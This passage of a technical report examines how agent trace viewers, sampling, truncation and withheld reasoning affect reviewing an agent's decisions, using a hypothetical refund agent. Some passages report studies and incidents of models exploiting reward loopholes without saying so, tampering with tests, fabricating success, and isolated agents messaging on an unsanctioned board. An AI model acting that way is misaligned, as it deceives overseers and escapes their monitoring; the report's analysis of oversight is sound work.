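4. Switch to the timeline, which is a waterfall, if the timing matters.
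5. Add a score or comment to the step.

In March 2025, Langfuse added a toggle between the tree and timeline, with the same measurements and scores in both (Marlies (2025), in *New Trace View*). LangChain's announcement of its own waterfall, *Waterfall graphs to spot latency bottlenecks in LangSmith*, presents it as a way to find delays, see which steps ran in parallel and improve response times, which are all tasks for an operator.

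The side of the viewer that shows the text has changed more. In November 2025, *Langfuse for Agents* (Nimar, 2025) introduced a list of all the tools available to the model at the top of each model call. The numbers on the tools match those on the model's calls, so a reviewer can quickly see which tools the agent didn't call. In LangSmith, a step with the type `retriever` shows each document's contents and metadata (LangChain), so the "superseded" label would be visible even if the search system stored it separately from the page's text.

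Agent trace viewers can hold a lot of text. In *When Agentic Executions Fail*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) used Langfuse to record five multi-agent applications. Runs typically had between tens and a few hundred spans, and a representative run of a database-query assistant had 64. In another application, a span covering a group of agents' work on a book chapter lasted 132.5 seconds, and its output alone was 12,012 characters, or about four pages.

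Agent trace viewers have better search than the service-tracing tools that Davidson and colleagues examined, though it works differently in each product. LangChain's "Find" command searches only the selected run, not the rest of the trace. A user can also highlight a word and filter the main table by it. A reviewer who noticed "superseded" in one policy page could list other runs containing the word this way, to check whether the refund was an isolated case.

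### Graphs, sessions, scores and queues

Langfuse can draw a trace as a graph, with steps as nodes and arrows between them. It has a dedicated integration for agents built with LangGraph. For other agents, it infers the graph from the timing and nesting of observations, but only if the trace has at least one observation of a type other than `span`, `event` or `generation` (Langfuse's *Agent Graphs*). A trace containing only generations and tool calls recorded as plain spans would get no graph.

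*Graph View* (Kabardin, 2026) introduced two layouts in July 2026. The default, "aggregated", merges steps with the same name and shows how many times each ran. "Expanded" gives every call its own node. In the aggregated layout, the steps inside the refund run would become one `chat` node with a count of four and loops to `get_order`, `search_policy` and `issue_refund`. The nodes and arrows would be the same if the agent had issued the refund before searching for the policy. To check the order, a reviewer therefore needs the expanded layout, which would show the seven steps as a chain.

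Other products have their own charts. According to the tool survey in *ExecWeave* (Wong and Chen, 2026), W&B Weave, from Weights & Biases, records "calls" and offers tree, flame, composition and graph views. HoneyHive has a bubble chart with a column for each step and a row for each span type and name. Bubble size represents duration unless the user picks another measurement. In the refund run, `search_policy` would be the largest bubble and `issue_refund` the smallest.

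Langfuse optionally groups several traces from the same interaction, such as a chat, into a session. LangSmith's equivalent is the thread, which requires the developer to record a thread identifier. This grouping matters to a reviewer when the user's permission or an important fact came several messages earlier.

Scores, like OpenTelemetry's evaluation event, attach a judgment to a particular step. In LangSmith, each piece of feedback belongs to a single run and has a tag and a score, which can be a number or a category (LangChain). LangSmith also has annotation queues, which are lists of runs or threads waiting for a person to review them. A user can add a run from its details screen, but only after opening it and finding it interesting. People would have little reason to open the refund run, which had no errors and a satisfied customer.

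### Viewers that start from the transcript

Reviewers mostly want to read what the agent saw and wrote, in order. The span tree makes this awkward because the text is spread across many steps and each prompt repeats earlier messages. Nimar introduced a "Log View" in Langfuse that joins the data from every step into one long page, so a reader can search the whole trace with the browser's search.

LangSmith's "Trajectory" view reconstructs the conversation from the traces in a thread. It removes the nesting and shows each message once, in order of first appearance. (HoneyHive uses the same name for its bubble chart.) The refund run's trajectory would have eight messages: the customer's request, the model's three tool requests, the three results, and the final reply.

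LangChain recommends starting with the Trajectory view to find where something unexpected happened, then clicking the message to open the run that produced it. It describes Trajectory as the conversation layer and the screen with timing, errors and metadata as the debugging layer. Each block in the trajectory shows the model's name, tokens and cost, with any reasoning text the model returned in a collapsed section. Trajectory's order is better than the waterfall's for judging the refund, because the reviewer would read the superseded policy page immediately before the refund request.

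The trajectory shows only part of the trace. LangChain describes it as containing human, AI and tool messages, so a reviewer might have to open the details of a model call to read the instruction to refund only under the current policy. Developers can also exclude runs from the view by adding a key to their metadata. LangChain warns that the software checks only whether the key exists, so setting it to "false" still hides the run, although the run remains in the ordinary trace view. The software must also recognize messages to display them. LangChain's *Messages view trace format reference* gives the detection rules for developers whose framework the software does not support automatically.

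Inspect, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute for testing models and agents, puts the transcript before the span tree because researchers need to know how the model did on each task and why. A test consists of many samples, each a separate task, and Inspect's log viewer opens on a list of samples with their scores. Selecting a sample leads to its messages in order, including tool calls and results, and to a more detailed list of events that includes individual model calls. Inspect can also group events into nested spans.

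Showing the score first also has drawbacks. A refund run that passed the shop's database check would appear as a success in Inspect's list, so a reviewer who opened only failures would skip it. A reviewer who did open it would know the outcome before reading the decision, as Baron and Hershey's students did when they gave biased ratings.

Wang and colleagues find that Inspect and Phoenix cover different parts of the work. Inspect organizes tests, runs them in isolation and scores them, but it connects to outside agent programs mainly through adapters that users have to maintain and that can change how the agent runs. Phoenix records agents as they normally run but leaves the tests to its users. The paper presents the team's own system as a replacement, so it probably emphasizes the gaps in both tools.

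Docent, which the research organization Transluce released in 2025, starts with a question about many transcripts. The user loads a collection of agent runs and describes a behavior in ordinary language. A language model reads the transcripts, returns the cases it classifies as matches with citations to the relevant passages, and can group similar cases. The shop could ask for runs in which the agent relied on a document marked as out of date, and a reviewer could then check each cited passage. This search could find the refund run even without an error, delay or low score, as long as the transcripts included the policy page's text and the model interpreted the label correctly.

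## What is missing when prompts, reasoning or whole runs are not kept

A search like Docent's works only on stored text. Text from an agent's run may be missing because the instrumentation didn't record the prompts and tool results, a sampler discarded the whole run, or the model provider withheld the model's reasoning.

### The refund run without its text

With content capture off, a library that follows the GenAI conventions would leave this record of the refund run:

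| Span | Start (s) | Duration (s) | Status | Tokens in / out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `invoke_agent refund-agent` | 0 | 21.0 | Unset | 7,000 / 500 |
| `chat shop-model` | 0 | 4.0 | Unset | 1,000 / 160 |
| `execute_tool get_order` | 4.0 | 0.3 | Unset | |
| `chat shop-model` | 4.3 | 5.0 | Unset | 1,250 / 200 |
| `execute_tool search_policy` | 9.3 | 8.0 | Unset | |
| `chat shop-model` | 17.3 | 2.5 | Unset | 2,300 / 100 |
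| `execute_tool issue_refund` | 19.8 | 0.2 | Unset | |
| `chat shop-model` | 20.0 | 1.0 | Unset | 2,450 / 40 |

The record is missing the superseded policy page and anything the model wrote about why it granted the refund. It is also missing the arguments of `issue_refund`, so it would look the same if the agent had refunded $1,800 or paid the wrong customer.

A reviewer can recover some of this elsewhere. The payment system has the amount and order number, and the order database has the delivery date. The current policy page sets a 30-day limit, so the reviewer can work out that the shop paid a refund it did not owe.

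That establishes the outcome, but not whether the agent's decision was sound. The search might have returned an old page marked "superseded", an old page with no mark, or the current page, which the agent then misread. The decision was sound only in the second case. That case calls for fixing the shop's documents, while the other two call for fixing the agent's judgment. Unless the search service keeps its own logs, there is no way to tell which case occurred.

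Running the agent again may not reproduce the failure. Steinder and Franke (2026) point out in *Towards an Agent Operating System* that an agent can take a different path each time, even with identical inputs. The search index may also have changed since the original run.

Keeping text only for the step that failed can hide the cause of the failure. Steinder and Franke describe failures that appear long after their cause. For example, an agent reads an outdated memory record at step 3, which causes a failure at step 18. A team that stored only the text of step 18 would see the agent acting sensibly on false information, but could not find where that information came from.

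### Sampling before a run starts

Dapper's engineers could discard 1,023 of every 1,024 traces because a notable pattern in a busy service turns up thousands of times. If a fault occurs in only three agent runs, the probability that the same sampling rate keeps at least one of them is

1 − (1,023/1,024)³ ≈ 0.3%

Keeping 1 run in 100 raises the chance of having at least one of the three to about 3%. For a 95% chance, the shop would have to store about 63% of its runs.

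Few agents have enough traffic to justify sampling. OpenTelemetry's *Sampling* suggests considering it at 1,000 or more traces per second, especially when most traffic is healthy and varies little. It advises against sampling for services that produce tens of small traces per second or fewer, and for organizations whose regulators forbid them to drop data. A shop with 10,000 refund runs a day has one about every nine seconds. Its traces are not small if they include text, but the shop can reduce storage in other ways.

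The team that runs an agent may not control which of its runs are sampled. *Sampling Strategies*, from the open-source search and monitoring project OpenSearch, describes a common sampler that follows the calling program's decision, so it drops the new spans if the caller's trace was not selected. Suppose the shop's website keeps 1% of its traces and passes its trace context to the refund agent. The sampler would drop the traces of 99% of the agent's runs, even if the agent's developers had set the rate to 100%. They can avoid this by starting a new trace for each agent run and connecting it to the website's trace with a span link.

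Random sampling is enough when a reviewer only needs to estimate how common a problem is. If 200 of the day's 10,000 runs relied on a superseded policy, a random 500 would contain about ten of them, enough for a rough estimate. Sigelman and colleagues supported such estimates in Dapper, whose newer sampling scheme stored the sampling probability with each trace so that analysis tools could scale up the counts. But the shop can also draw 500 runs for people to read from a complete archive, and it would still have the other 9,500 when a customer complains.

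### Sampling after a run ends

Engineers call the sampling described so far head sampling, because it happens at the start of a trace. Tail sampling waits until most or all of the spans have arrived and then applies rules to them. A typical configuration, like the example in OpenSearch's guide, works as follows:

1. Hold the spans of each trace in memory for a set time, such as 30 seconds.
2. Keep the trace if any span has the status Error.
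3. Keep it if the whole trace took longer than a limit, such as 5,000 milliseconds.
4. Otherwise, keep it with a small fixed probability.

MLflow's *Sampling Strategies for Distributed Systems Observability* recommends much the same rules, plus one that keeps rare types of operation. OpenTelemetry explains that a developer debugging a system may care only about traces with errors or delays.

The refund run has no errors, so whether it is kept depends on the time limit. A five-second limit suits web requests, but the policy search alone takes eight seconds, so that limit would keep nearly every agent run and barely reduce storage. The shop would probably raise it. With a 30-second limit, the 21-second refund run would be left to the random rule, which would usually discard it.

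If the agent had behaved well, its third model call, ending at 19.8 seconds, would have requested another policy search, which would have returned the current page at 27.8 seconds. If the agent had then taken 3.5 seconds to write a refusal, the run would have lasted 31.3 seconds and the sampler would have kept it as slow. Because checking takes time, the rule would keep the careful run and probably drop the careless one.

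This is avoidable, since tail sampling can also use attributes. The shop could keep every run that contains an `issue_refund` span, which would be a large improvement. It would still miss the opposite mistake, refusing a refund the customer is owed, because those runs have no `issue_refund` span. Keeping every run in which a customer asks for a refund would catch both mistakes, but the shop's program would need to label those runs with an attribute.

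Long runs are also a problem, because a sampler that waits 30 seconds would decide whether to keep an hour-long run before the later spans existed. The shop could lengthen the wait, but the sampler would then have to hold more data in memory, including any captured text. OpenTelemetry already warns that tail sampling can require dozens or even hundreds of machines in large systems.

Operators lose much less than reviewers do when traces are discarded. In an example from the monitoring vendor Datadog, tail sampling cuts the volume of traces exported from an invented ride-hailing application by about 98%, but the metrics calculated from spans still cover all traffic, so the operator has correct averages and error rates. Reviewers have no comparable summary of whether the runs were sound, because somebody would have to judge each run before discarding it.

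### What full capture costs

Most of the cost of full capture comes from prompts that repeat the conversation so far. If each of a run's n calls adds k tokens, the first included, the earlier formula for prompt storage simplifies to

k·n(n + 1)/2

tokens, although the run has only k·n distinct ones. With 50 calls that each add 2,000 tokens, the shop would store 2.55 million tokens for 100,000 distinct ones. The ratio is (n + 1)/2, or 25.5 here.

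At about four bytes per token, the 50-call run takes up 10.2 megabytes with full capture and 0.4 megabytes if the shop stores each token once. For 10,000 such runs, that is 102 gigabytes a day compared with 4, or about 3 terabytes compared with 120 gigabytes over 30 days. Full capture would be a real expense for a small shop, while 120 gigabytes fits easily on a laptop. These figures leave out the tool results that the instrumentation also records on tool spans, which would add a little to both.

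### Truncation, deduplication and external storage

Truncation is the simplest way to save space, and it can happen without a team choosing it if the trace store limits size. The information a reviewer loses depends on where the text is cut.

Suppose the store accepts 5,000 characters per attribute and the library writes the refund agent's third prompt as one string. The prompt has 2,300 tokens, or about 9,200 characters. The policy page comes last because it is the newest message, and it begins at around character 5,800. The stored copy would contain the start of the conversation and the order record but none of the policy page, so a reviewer could easily conclude that the agent had issued the refund without seeing any policy. Because new messages are added at the end of the prompt, cutting the end removes the most recent information, which is usually what the next decision depended on.

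OpenTelemetry suggests that libraries shorten individual messages instead and keep the list's structure. This is much better because every message still appears, but shortening can remove an exception from the last paragraph of a long policy.

Deduplication stores each message once and records each prompt as a list of references. A program can calculate a short fingerprint of each message's text and store the text only if the fingerprint is new. In the 50-call run, if each call adds two messages, the lists contain 2,550 references. At 32 bytes each, the references take up about 82 kilobytes, and the whole run takes up roughly half a megabyte instead of ten.

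Deduplication done this way loses nothing. A simpler version records only the new messages at each step and assumes that each prompt equals the previous one plus those messages. That assumption fails when an agent program removes old tool results or replaces a long conversation with a summary, as Codex does. The reviewer then reads a reconstructed prompt that the model never received, which may contain information the agent had lost. Viewers that show each message once have the same weakness if they don't mark where the program shortened the conversation.

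Storing the text outside the spans can preserve everything at first, but the reviewer then needs access to two systems. The spans and the text may be deleted on different dates, and a customer may dispute a refund months after both are gone. The reviewer may also have permission to open only one of the systems. If a library uploads the text in the background, a crash can lose the text of the program's last few steps, which an investigator will want most.

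### What model providers return of the reasoning

Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer or request a tool call. Most providers no longer return that text, so a developer cannot record it even by logging everything sent to and from the model.

According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, while the Claude 4 models return a summary. By late 2026, no setting returned the full reasoning as readable text; it comes back encrypted in the signature field. Anthropic's *Thinking* explains that a different model writes the summary, and that newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5, omit even the summary unless the developer asks for it.

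| Models | Full text | Readable summary | Encrypted copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude | No | On request for newer models, by default on Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models | Yes |
| OpenAI's hosted models, June 2026 | No | On request, for models that support it | On request |
| Google's Gemini, mid-2026 | No | On request, and sometimes empty | Yes |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss, which developers can run themselves | Yes | Not needed | Not needed |

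OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, which covers models up to GPT-5.5, also describes a count of reasoning tokens. In its example, 1,024 of a reply's 1,186 output tokens were reasoning. A developer who requests neither the summary nor the encrypted copy gets only this count. In the refund run, a reviewer might learn that 70 of the third model call's 100 output tokens were reasoning, but not what that reasoning contained.

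Google's *Gemini thinking* describes an encrypted signature that is always present and a summary that may be empty. The Japanese edition of the guide, *Gemini が考えています*, says that only the final output is returned by default. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* describes a separate channel for the reasoning, so a team running the model on its own computers could store all of it.

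A model may not return a reasoning summary even when one is requested. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, OpenAI's staff attributed missing summaries from o3 to a fault that was more common in long conversations and when the model called tools before answering. A later staff reply called the omissions "known and expected" for some requests that included tools, and said that summaries were more reliable without tools. Because agents rely on tools, the gaps fell mainly on the runs a reviewer would care about. By the time of that reply, OpenAI had improved the process for its GPT-5 models.

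A developer may not notice that text is missing until someone needs it. In *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, McCanna describes looking for the reasoning of Anthropic's coding agent in the session logs it had saved on his computer. He found a signature of about 600 characters and no reasoning text.

Developers cannot reliably get around this by asking the model to explain itself. Anthropic warns that several of its models may refuse to reproduce their internal reasoning in the reply. Some of these models write short progress notes between tool calls for the person watching the agent, and developers can choose to receive a summary of each note. In the refund run, a note before the `issue_refund` call might mention the 60-day limit. However, the model can skip any of these notes, and it writes fewer in long chains of tool calls.

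### Encrypted reasoning is part of the next prompt

When an agent uses tools, the program has to send the encrypted reasoning back with the next request, and the provider decrypts it so the model can continue. Part of the model's input is therefore text the reviewer can't read. A complete log of the refund run might show the instructions, the order and the policy page in the third prompt, but not a conclusion the model reached in its reasoning during the second call, such as a guess that refund limits rarely change.

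The log can also include reasoning that the model never received. Claude models can read encrypted reasoning from only some other Claude models, and when a program switches to a model that can't read the earlier reasoning, Anthropic drops it without an error. A run that switched from Claude Fable 5.1 to Claude Opus 5.5 halfway through would continue without the earlier reasoning, even though the program had sent it.

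Encryption also limits experiments on a recorded run. To test whether the superseded page caused the refund, a reviewer could replace it with the current page, keep everything else the same, and ask the model again. But Anthropic now returns an error if the instructions, tools or earlier messages don't match those that produced the reasoning. A developer can have the reasoning removed so that the altered request succeeds, but the model then decides without it. Repeating the test many times with each page can still show how the page affects the model's choices in general, though it can't recreate the original decision with only the page changed.

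### Whether stated reasoning reflects the real reasons

Even full reasoning text may leave out what drove a decision. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) reports a test in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favored a certain answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably influenced it. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%.

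In a second experiment, the team trained models on tasks with a loophole that earned reward for wrong answers. The models learned to use the loophole on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the six training environments they mentioned it in fewer than 2% of cases.

The models could use the hints without any reasoning, which probably made the hints easy to leave out of the written reasoning. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported later in 2025 that models nearly always revealed their use of a clue when they had to work through it step by step. Developers have since replaced the models in both studies several times, so the exact rates are a poor guide to models in use today. It still seems plausible that an agent's reasoning is more likely to omit a simple influence than a calculation the agent had to carry out in writing.

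In the refund run, a note in the order record that the customer spends a lot might influence the agent. Even if the reasoning discussed only the policy, a reviewer could not conclude that the note had no effect. A better check, using the researchers' method, is to run the step many times with and without the note and compare how often the agent grants the refund, which requires the recorded prompt. A summary of the reasoning adds further doubt, because a second model has decided which parts to pass on.

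### The case for keeping less

OpenTelemetry leaves text out by default for good privacy and access reasons. A store of every customer conversation is a risk even if nobody reviews a run.

These reasons support keeping the text somewhere with tighter access and a deletion date more than not keeping it. The cost argument is also weaker than it looks, because deduplication removes most of the volume. OpenTelemetry notes that building and maintaining a good sampling system can cost more than storing the data, and mentions low-cost storage for traces that the sampler did not select.

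A shop that legally cannot keep the text can still record facts that are not personal, such as each search result's document identifier, its version and whether it was marked as superseded at the time. In the refund run, one such attribute would help a reviewer more than all the times and token counts. The shop could also require `issue_refund` to take the identifier of the policy page that permits the refund, so that a program could reject a refund based on a superseded page before any money moved. But developers have to guess in advance which facts will matter. If a customer's message contained text designed to trick the agent and the shop had not kept it, the document versions would not reveal the trick.

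The case for not keeping reasoning text is stronger, because a reviewer can judge whether a decision was sound from the prompt and the action alone. The refund was unsound whatever the model wrote about it. But the reasoning would help the shop choose a fix. If the model overlooked the word "superseded", the shop might make the label more prominent. If it noticed the word and went ahead anyway, the shop might need stricter instructions or a check in the tool.

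Reasoning matters more when an agent may be cheating. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) used one OpenAI model to monitor another that was learning to write code and sometimes passed tests by tampering with them. The monitor caught 95% of the cheating when it could read the reasoning, and 60% when it could see only the actions and outputs. The monitor was a model looking for a known kind of cheating, and a person with more time might do better from the actions alone. But the gap is large, and the hosted models in the table above return at most a summary of their reasoning.

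## How duration, status and parent links can mislead a reviewer

If the shop keeps every prompt, tool result and reasoning summary from the refund run, a reviewer can read the superseded policy page and the instruction to use only the current one. But they first have to find that text among eight spans, or 602 in a long run. The viewer's visual cues are bar widths, error marks and indentation, which come from fields designed for finding slow and broken services. Each cue can lead a reviewer to the wrong step, and a step the agent skipped has no span to find.

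### The refund has the shortest bar

A waterfall gives the most space to the slowest steps. The table ranks the seven steps of the refund run by duration.

| Rank | Step | Duration (s) | Can the shop undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `search_policy` | 8.0 | Nothing to undo |
| 2 | Second `chat` | 5.0 | Nothing to undo |
| 3 | First `chat` | 4.0 | Nothing to undo |
| 4 | Third `chat`, decides to refund | 2.5 | Yes, until the program acts on it |
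| 5 | Fourth `chat`, writes the reply | 1.0 | Not after the customer has read it |
| 6 | `get_order` | 0.3 | Nothing to undo |
| 7 | `issue_refund` | 0.2 | Only if the customer returns the money |

A reviewer who read the steps in order of bar width would reach the unsound decision fourth and the refund last.

The widths of the model-call bars also mean little to a reviewer. All four calls in the refund run produce 40 tokens per second, so each bar's width depends on how much the model wrote. Another 200 tokens of padding in the refund request would make the third bar three times as wide without improving the decision.

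A viewer could instead emphasize steps by their consequences. Steinder and Franke argue that the platform running an agent should classify each tool call as reversible, compensable or irreversible, and require extra authorization for irreversible calls. A call is compensable if a later action can make up for it, as when a shop cancels an order it placed by mistake. They propose this classification for blocking dangerous calls and do not test it, but a viewer could use the same labels to draw `issue_refund` in a strong color with a minimum width, or to list all the irreversible calls above the waterfall. If only three of a long run's 300 tool calls were irreversible, the reviewer could start from three rows instead of 602.

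Developers could label each tool once, so no model would have to judge individual calls. But a $5 refund and a $5,000 refund would then get the same color, unless the developers also wrote a rule based on the amount. The color would also mark the payment rather than the decision behind it, so a run in which the agent wrongly refused a refund might have no call to color.

### A call can complete and still be wrong

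Every span in the refund run has the status Unset. `search_policy` returned a page and the third model call returned a valid tool request, so neither produced an error. Steinder and Franke similarly note that a bad plan can arrive with HTTP 200, the web's code for a successful request. They also list agents that act on stale information, agents that misunderstand each other, errors that spread silently, and agents that hide their own failures. None of these problems has to produce an error status.

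When a span has an error, the cause is often elsewhere. *Agent System Operations* (2026), a survey of methods for running agent systems, describes a case where one agent changes a data format, then a second agent's request to an outside service fails, and then a third agent's check fails. A viewer that highlights errors would highlight the second and third agents, although the first caused the problem.

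*AgentTrace* (Wang, 2026) describes a similar case. A coding agent writes `=` where it needs `==`, a reviewing agent approves the code, and another agent gets a syntax error when it runs the tests, two steps after the mistake. Given the whole trace, GPT-4 identified the step with the error as the cause.

Wang and colleagues, who built the agent auditing engine described earlier, write that status and context help locate failures. This is true of timeouts and crashes. If `search_policy` had timed out and the agent had refunded the customer anyway, a reviewer could have used the error to find the right part of the run. The mistake, though, would be the model call that went ahead without a policy.

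Several researchers want viewers to separate different kinds of problem. *From Anomalies to Failures* (2026) distinguishes anomalies, errors and failures, and connects them in a graph. In the refund run, the anomaly might be the superseded page in the search results, the error might be the decision to rely on it, and the failure might be the $180 that the shop did not owe. CEG-Agent builds these graphs from traces, so a reviewer would be reading one model's interpretation of another model's run. It outperformed other agents at the task. AI agents also helped to settle the correct answers for the test set, though the researchers checked that set against one curated by experts.

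### Comparing the report with the machine

A span's status also depends on the program that reports it. Steinder and Franke warn that agents under pressure can fabricate success or delete evidence of failure. Wong and Chen point out that even an honest record of a shell command does not prove that the corresponding process ran. Their tool, ExecWeave, keeps the agent program's reports separate from what the computer observed:

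1. An adapter for the agent program records its agents, model calls and tool calls.
2. A separate collector checks the computer's processes and network connections at short intervals and watches for changes to files.
3. For each tool call that contains a command, ExecWeave can look for a matching process, within at most three seconds by default.
4. If it finds exactly one, it links the process to the tool call and labels the link as inferred and not causal. If it finds none or several, it adds no link.

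ExecWeave also grades the evidence for its findings. An effect that the operating system attributed to a particular process gets an A, while a guess such as the link in step 4 gets a D. A reader can see which connections to trust, whereas an ordinary waterfall draws every row the same way.

Wong and Chen tested how often the collector missed short processes. When it checked every half second, it detected 13 of 30 processes that each lasted about a quarter of a second, close to the duration of `issue_refund`. Missed processes can also create false links, because ExecWeave may link to a similar process that the collector did detect.

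The collector made three test programs take a median of 62%, 85% and 409% longer. These programs mainly wrote files and started processes, so an agent that spends most of its time waiting for a model would probably slow down less. Wong and Chen did not test whether ExecWeave helps people find problems faster or more accurately.

ExecWeave suits coding agents, which run many commands on one computer. In the refund run, it could show that the shop's program connected to the payment service, but not what happened there. Even proof that the payment went through would not show whether the agent should have made it.

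### How the policy page reached the decision

A parent link records which operation started another. `invoke_agent` started all seven steps in the refund run, so their parent links are identical even though they received different information.

| Step | Parent | What it received |
|---|---|---|
| First `chat` | `invoke_agent` | Instructions and the customer's request |
| `get_order` | `invoke_agent` | The order number from the first model call |
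| Second `chat` | `invoke_agent` | The earlier prompt, plus the order record |
| `search_policy` | `invoke_agent` | The search query from the second model call |
| Third `chat` | `invoke_agent` | The earlier prompt, plus the superseded policy page |
| `issue_refund` | `invoke_agent` | The order number and amount from the third model call |
| Fourth `chat` | `invoke_agent` | The earlier prompt, plus the refund confirmation |

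The agent program put the page that `search_policy` returned into the third prompt, but the parent fields do not record this. A viewer draws the two steps as neighboring rows with the same indentation, as it would two unrelated steps.

A library could make each tool call a child of the model call that requested it. `issue_refund` would then appear under the third `chat`, showing that this model call chose the refund. But `search_policy` would appear under the second `chat`, so the policy page and the decision based on it would be in different branches. A prompt usually contains text from many earlier steps, but a span can have only one parent.

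Wang and colleagues describe their traces as "a causal account of agent behavior". Parent links are causal in that they show which operations started which others. The same paper mentions that a tool's result can influence the agent's next decision, and a reviewer most needs to follow this second kind of cause.

### Links between a prompt and its sources

Span links can supply some of the missing connections. The refund agent's program puts the tool results into the third prompt, so it could link the third `chat` to `get_order` and `search_policy`. A viewer with access to the full text could also work out these links afterward, because each tool result in the prompt has the same call identifier as the span that produced it.

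Long runs need a lot of links. If an agent makes n model calls with one tool call between each pair, and every prompt includes all the earlier results, linking each prompt to its sources takes

0 + 1 + 2 + … + (n − 1) = n(n − 1)/2

links. That is 6 for the refund run and 45,150 for a run with 301 model calls. A viewer that drew them all would show every model call connected to every earlier tool call, which a reviewer could have guessed. Linking each prompt only to its newest result would take 300 links in the long run, but would miss a decision that relied on something from 200 steps earlier.

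A link of this kind shows that information was available to the model, but not that the information changed or justified the model's decision. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on agent records, defines nine relations that separate these possibilities. The table applies four of them to the superseded page and the third model call.

| Relation | Question | Answer in the refund run | How to find out |
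|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Did the step receive the page? | Yes | Read the log |
| Depend-on | Would the step have been different without it? | Probably | Replay the step or track the flow of information |
| Support | Does the page justify the step? | No | A person or model judges the content |
| Invalidate | Has something made the page unusable? | Yes, the current policy replaced it | Judge which page has authority, and when |

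Replays like those described earlier can test whether a decision depended on a page. If the agent granted the refund in 90 of 100 replays with the page and 20 of 100 without it, the page clearly made a difference. But a current page that allowed the refund could produce the same numbers, in which case the refund would be sound. The survey warns that a tool result can influence a decision without justifying it, and that a false memory can lead to an action without providing any support for it.

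In their survey, Wang and colleagues advise a team that must later explain its agent's actions to keep logging at the level of steps and spend the rest of the budget on the ability to replay steps and a procedure for people to judge whether evidence supports an action. Recording every token would provide neither. The advice follows from their definitions and is not a measured result. They selected the survey's 71 works by following citations, and no second person checked their coding.

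### Following dependence backward

Some tools build a dependence graph from ordinary logs. Wang's AgentTrace connects three kinds of pairs: consecutive actions by the same agent, a message and the action that receives it, and an action that produces a value and one that uses it. It starts from a step with an error, follows the connections backward and ranks the earlier steps by how likely they are to be the cause.

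Wang tested AgentTrace on 550 invented failures of 8 to 15 steps each. It ranked the true cause first in 94.9% of cases, and in 87.3% when it used only each step's position in the run. Because 60% of the faults were at step 2 or 3, much of the score probably came from learning where faults tended to be. Wang plausibly argues that early mistakes also do the most damage in deployed systems, but did not test this on production traces.

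The refund run has no error to start from, so a reviewer could start from `issue_refund` instead, perhaps because the viewer had colored it as irreversible. Since one agent performed every step, AgentTrace would connect them all in a single chain, and the backward search could return all five earlier steps. In Wang's test set, 61% of the connections were between consecutive actions by one agent, and such connections add little information beyond the order of the rows.

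*Agent System Operations* describes GraphTracer, which maps how information moved between agents and follows it back from an error. This is better suited to systems with many agents, where order alone is little evidence of which agent informed which.

### Memory from an earlier run

Information can also pass from one run to another. Suppose that in March the refund agent saved a note that customers have 60 days to ask for a refund, which was the policy at the time. In the run under review, it reads this note instead of searching for the policy, and grants the refund. The trace would show the memory read and, with full content capture, the note. The policy page that the note came from would be in the March trace, which has a different trace identifier.

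The reviewer needs to know what the agent could tell about the note. Saving it was reasonable in March. If the note had a date and the agent had instructions to check older notes, relying on it was unsound. If the note looked like a current rule, the agent may have acted reasonably, and the shop should fix its memory system.

Steinder and Franke point out that agent memory often retrieves the record most similar to the current question, and that similarity is a poor guide to whether a record is still true. They add that OpenTelemetry spans do not capture how fresh a memory is. They want traces to connect each output to the memories behind it and record how fresh those memories are.

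The shop could do this with span links, which can connect spans in different traces. Its program would save the trace and span identifiers of the March step with the note, and add a link to that step whenever an agent read the note. The link would be useless if the shop had deleted the March trace, so the note should also include its date and the identifier of the policy page. When the shop changed the policy, it could find every note based on the old page and correct or remove it.

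None of this would show that the note caused the refund, which would again take replays.

### Agents that share a channel

Similar problems arise when several agents write to the same place. Suppose a second agent at the shop posts in a shared channel that the 60-day limit applies to all orders this month, and the refund agent reads the message before deciding. The two agents' steps are in different traces if they run separately, or in different branches of one tree if a coordinating agent started both, so no parent link connects the second agent to the decision.

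Siddharth and colleagues' agents each write a separate log. They suggest passing the trace context between agents over A2A, an agent communication protocol. Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues (2026), in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering*, built a tool that does something similar. It creates one span when an agent sends a message and another when an agent receives it. The sender puts the trace context in the message, and the receiver uses it to record how the two spans are related. The spans also identify the sender, the recipient and the message.

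The team tested the tool by delaying a single message by one second and measuring how much longer the whole run took. In a simple two-agent system, the run took about 1.3 seconds longer on average. In ChatDev, a larger system in which agents write software together, the average increase was 59 seconds and the median was 6.6. The gap suggests that a few very long runs raised the average, and since ChatDev's runs probably vary in length anyway, the delay may not have caused all of the increase. The experiment did not test whether the spans helped anyone judge an agent's decisions.

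A trace viewer can only link messages sent through channels that its developers have instrumented. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concerns OpenAI agents that used an unsanctioned message board. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents that were meant to stay isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages on it. If agents improvise a channel, for example by leaving notes in a shared file, the viewer will show ordinary file operations in separate trees. To connect them, a reviewer would have to notice that the agents used the same file and compare what one wrote with what another later read.

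### Steps that did not happen

The refund agent did not repeat its policy search or pass the case to staff, and a waterfall has no rows for steps that did not happen. A reviewer has to read the first search's result to see that a second search was necessary.

A viewer cannot list every step an agent did not take, because the list would be endless. The refund agent also did not check the customer's address or consult a second model. A missing step matters only if some rule or expectation called for it.

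The shop has such a rule for refunds. If a program checked each refund against its policy page, as suggested earlier, the viewer could show the result in a new row. In the refund run, that row would read "current policy: not found". The reviewer could then see the omission without relying on a model's opinion. But the check works only for procedures the shop can specify in advance, so it would not help with cases that no rule covers, where judgment matters most.

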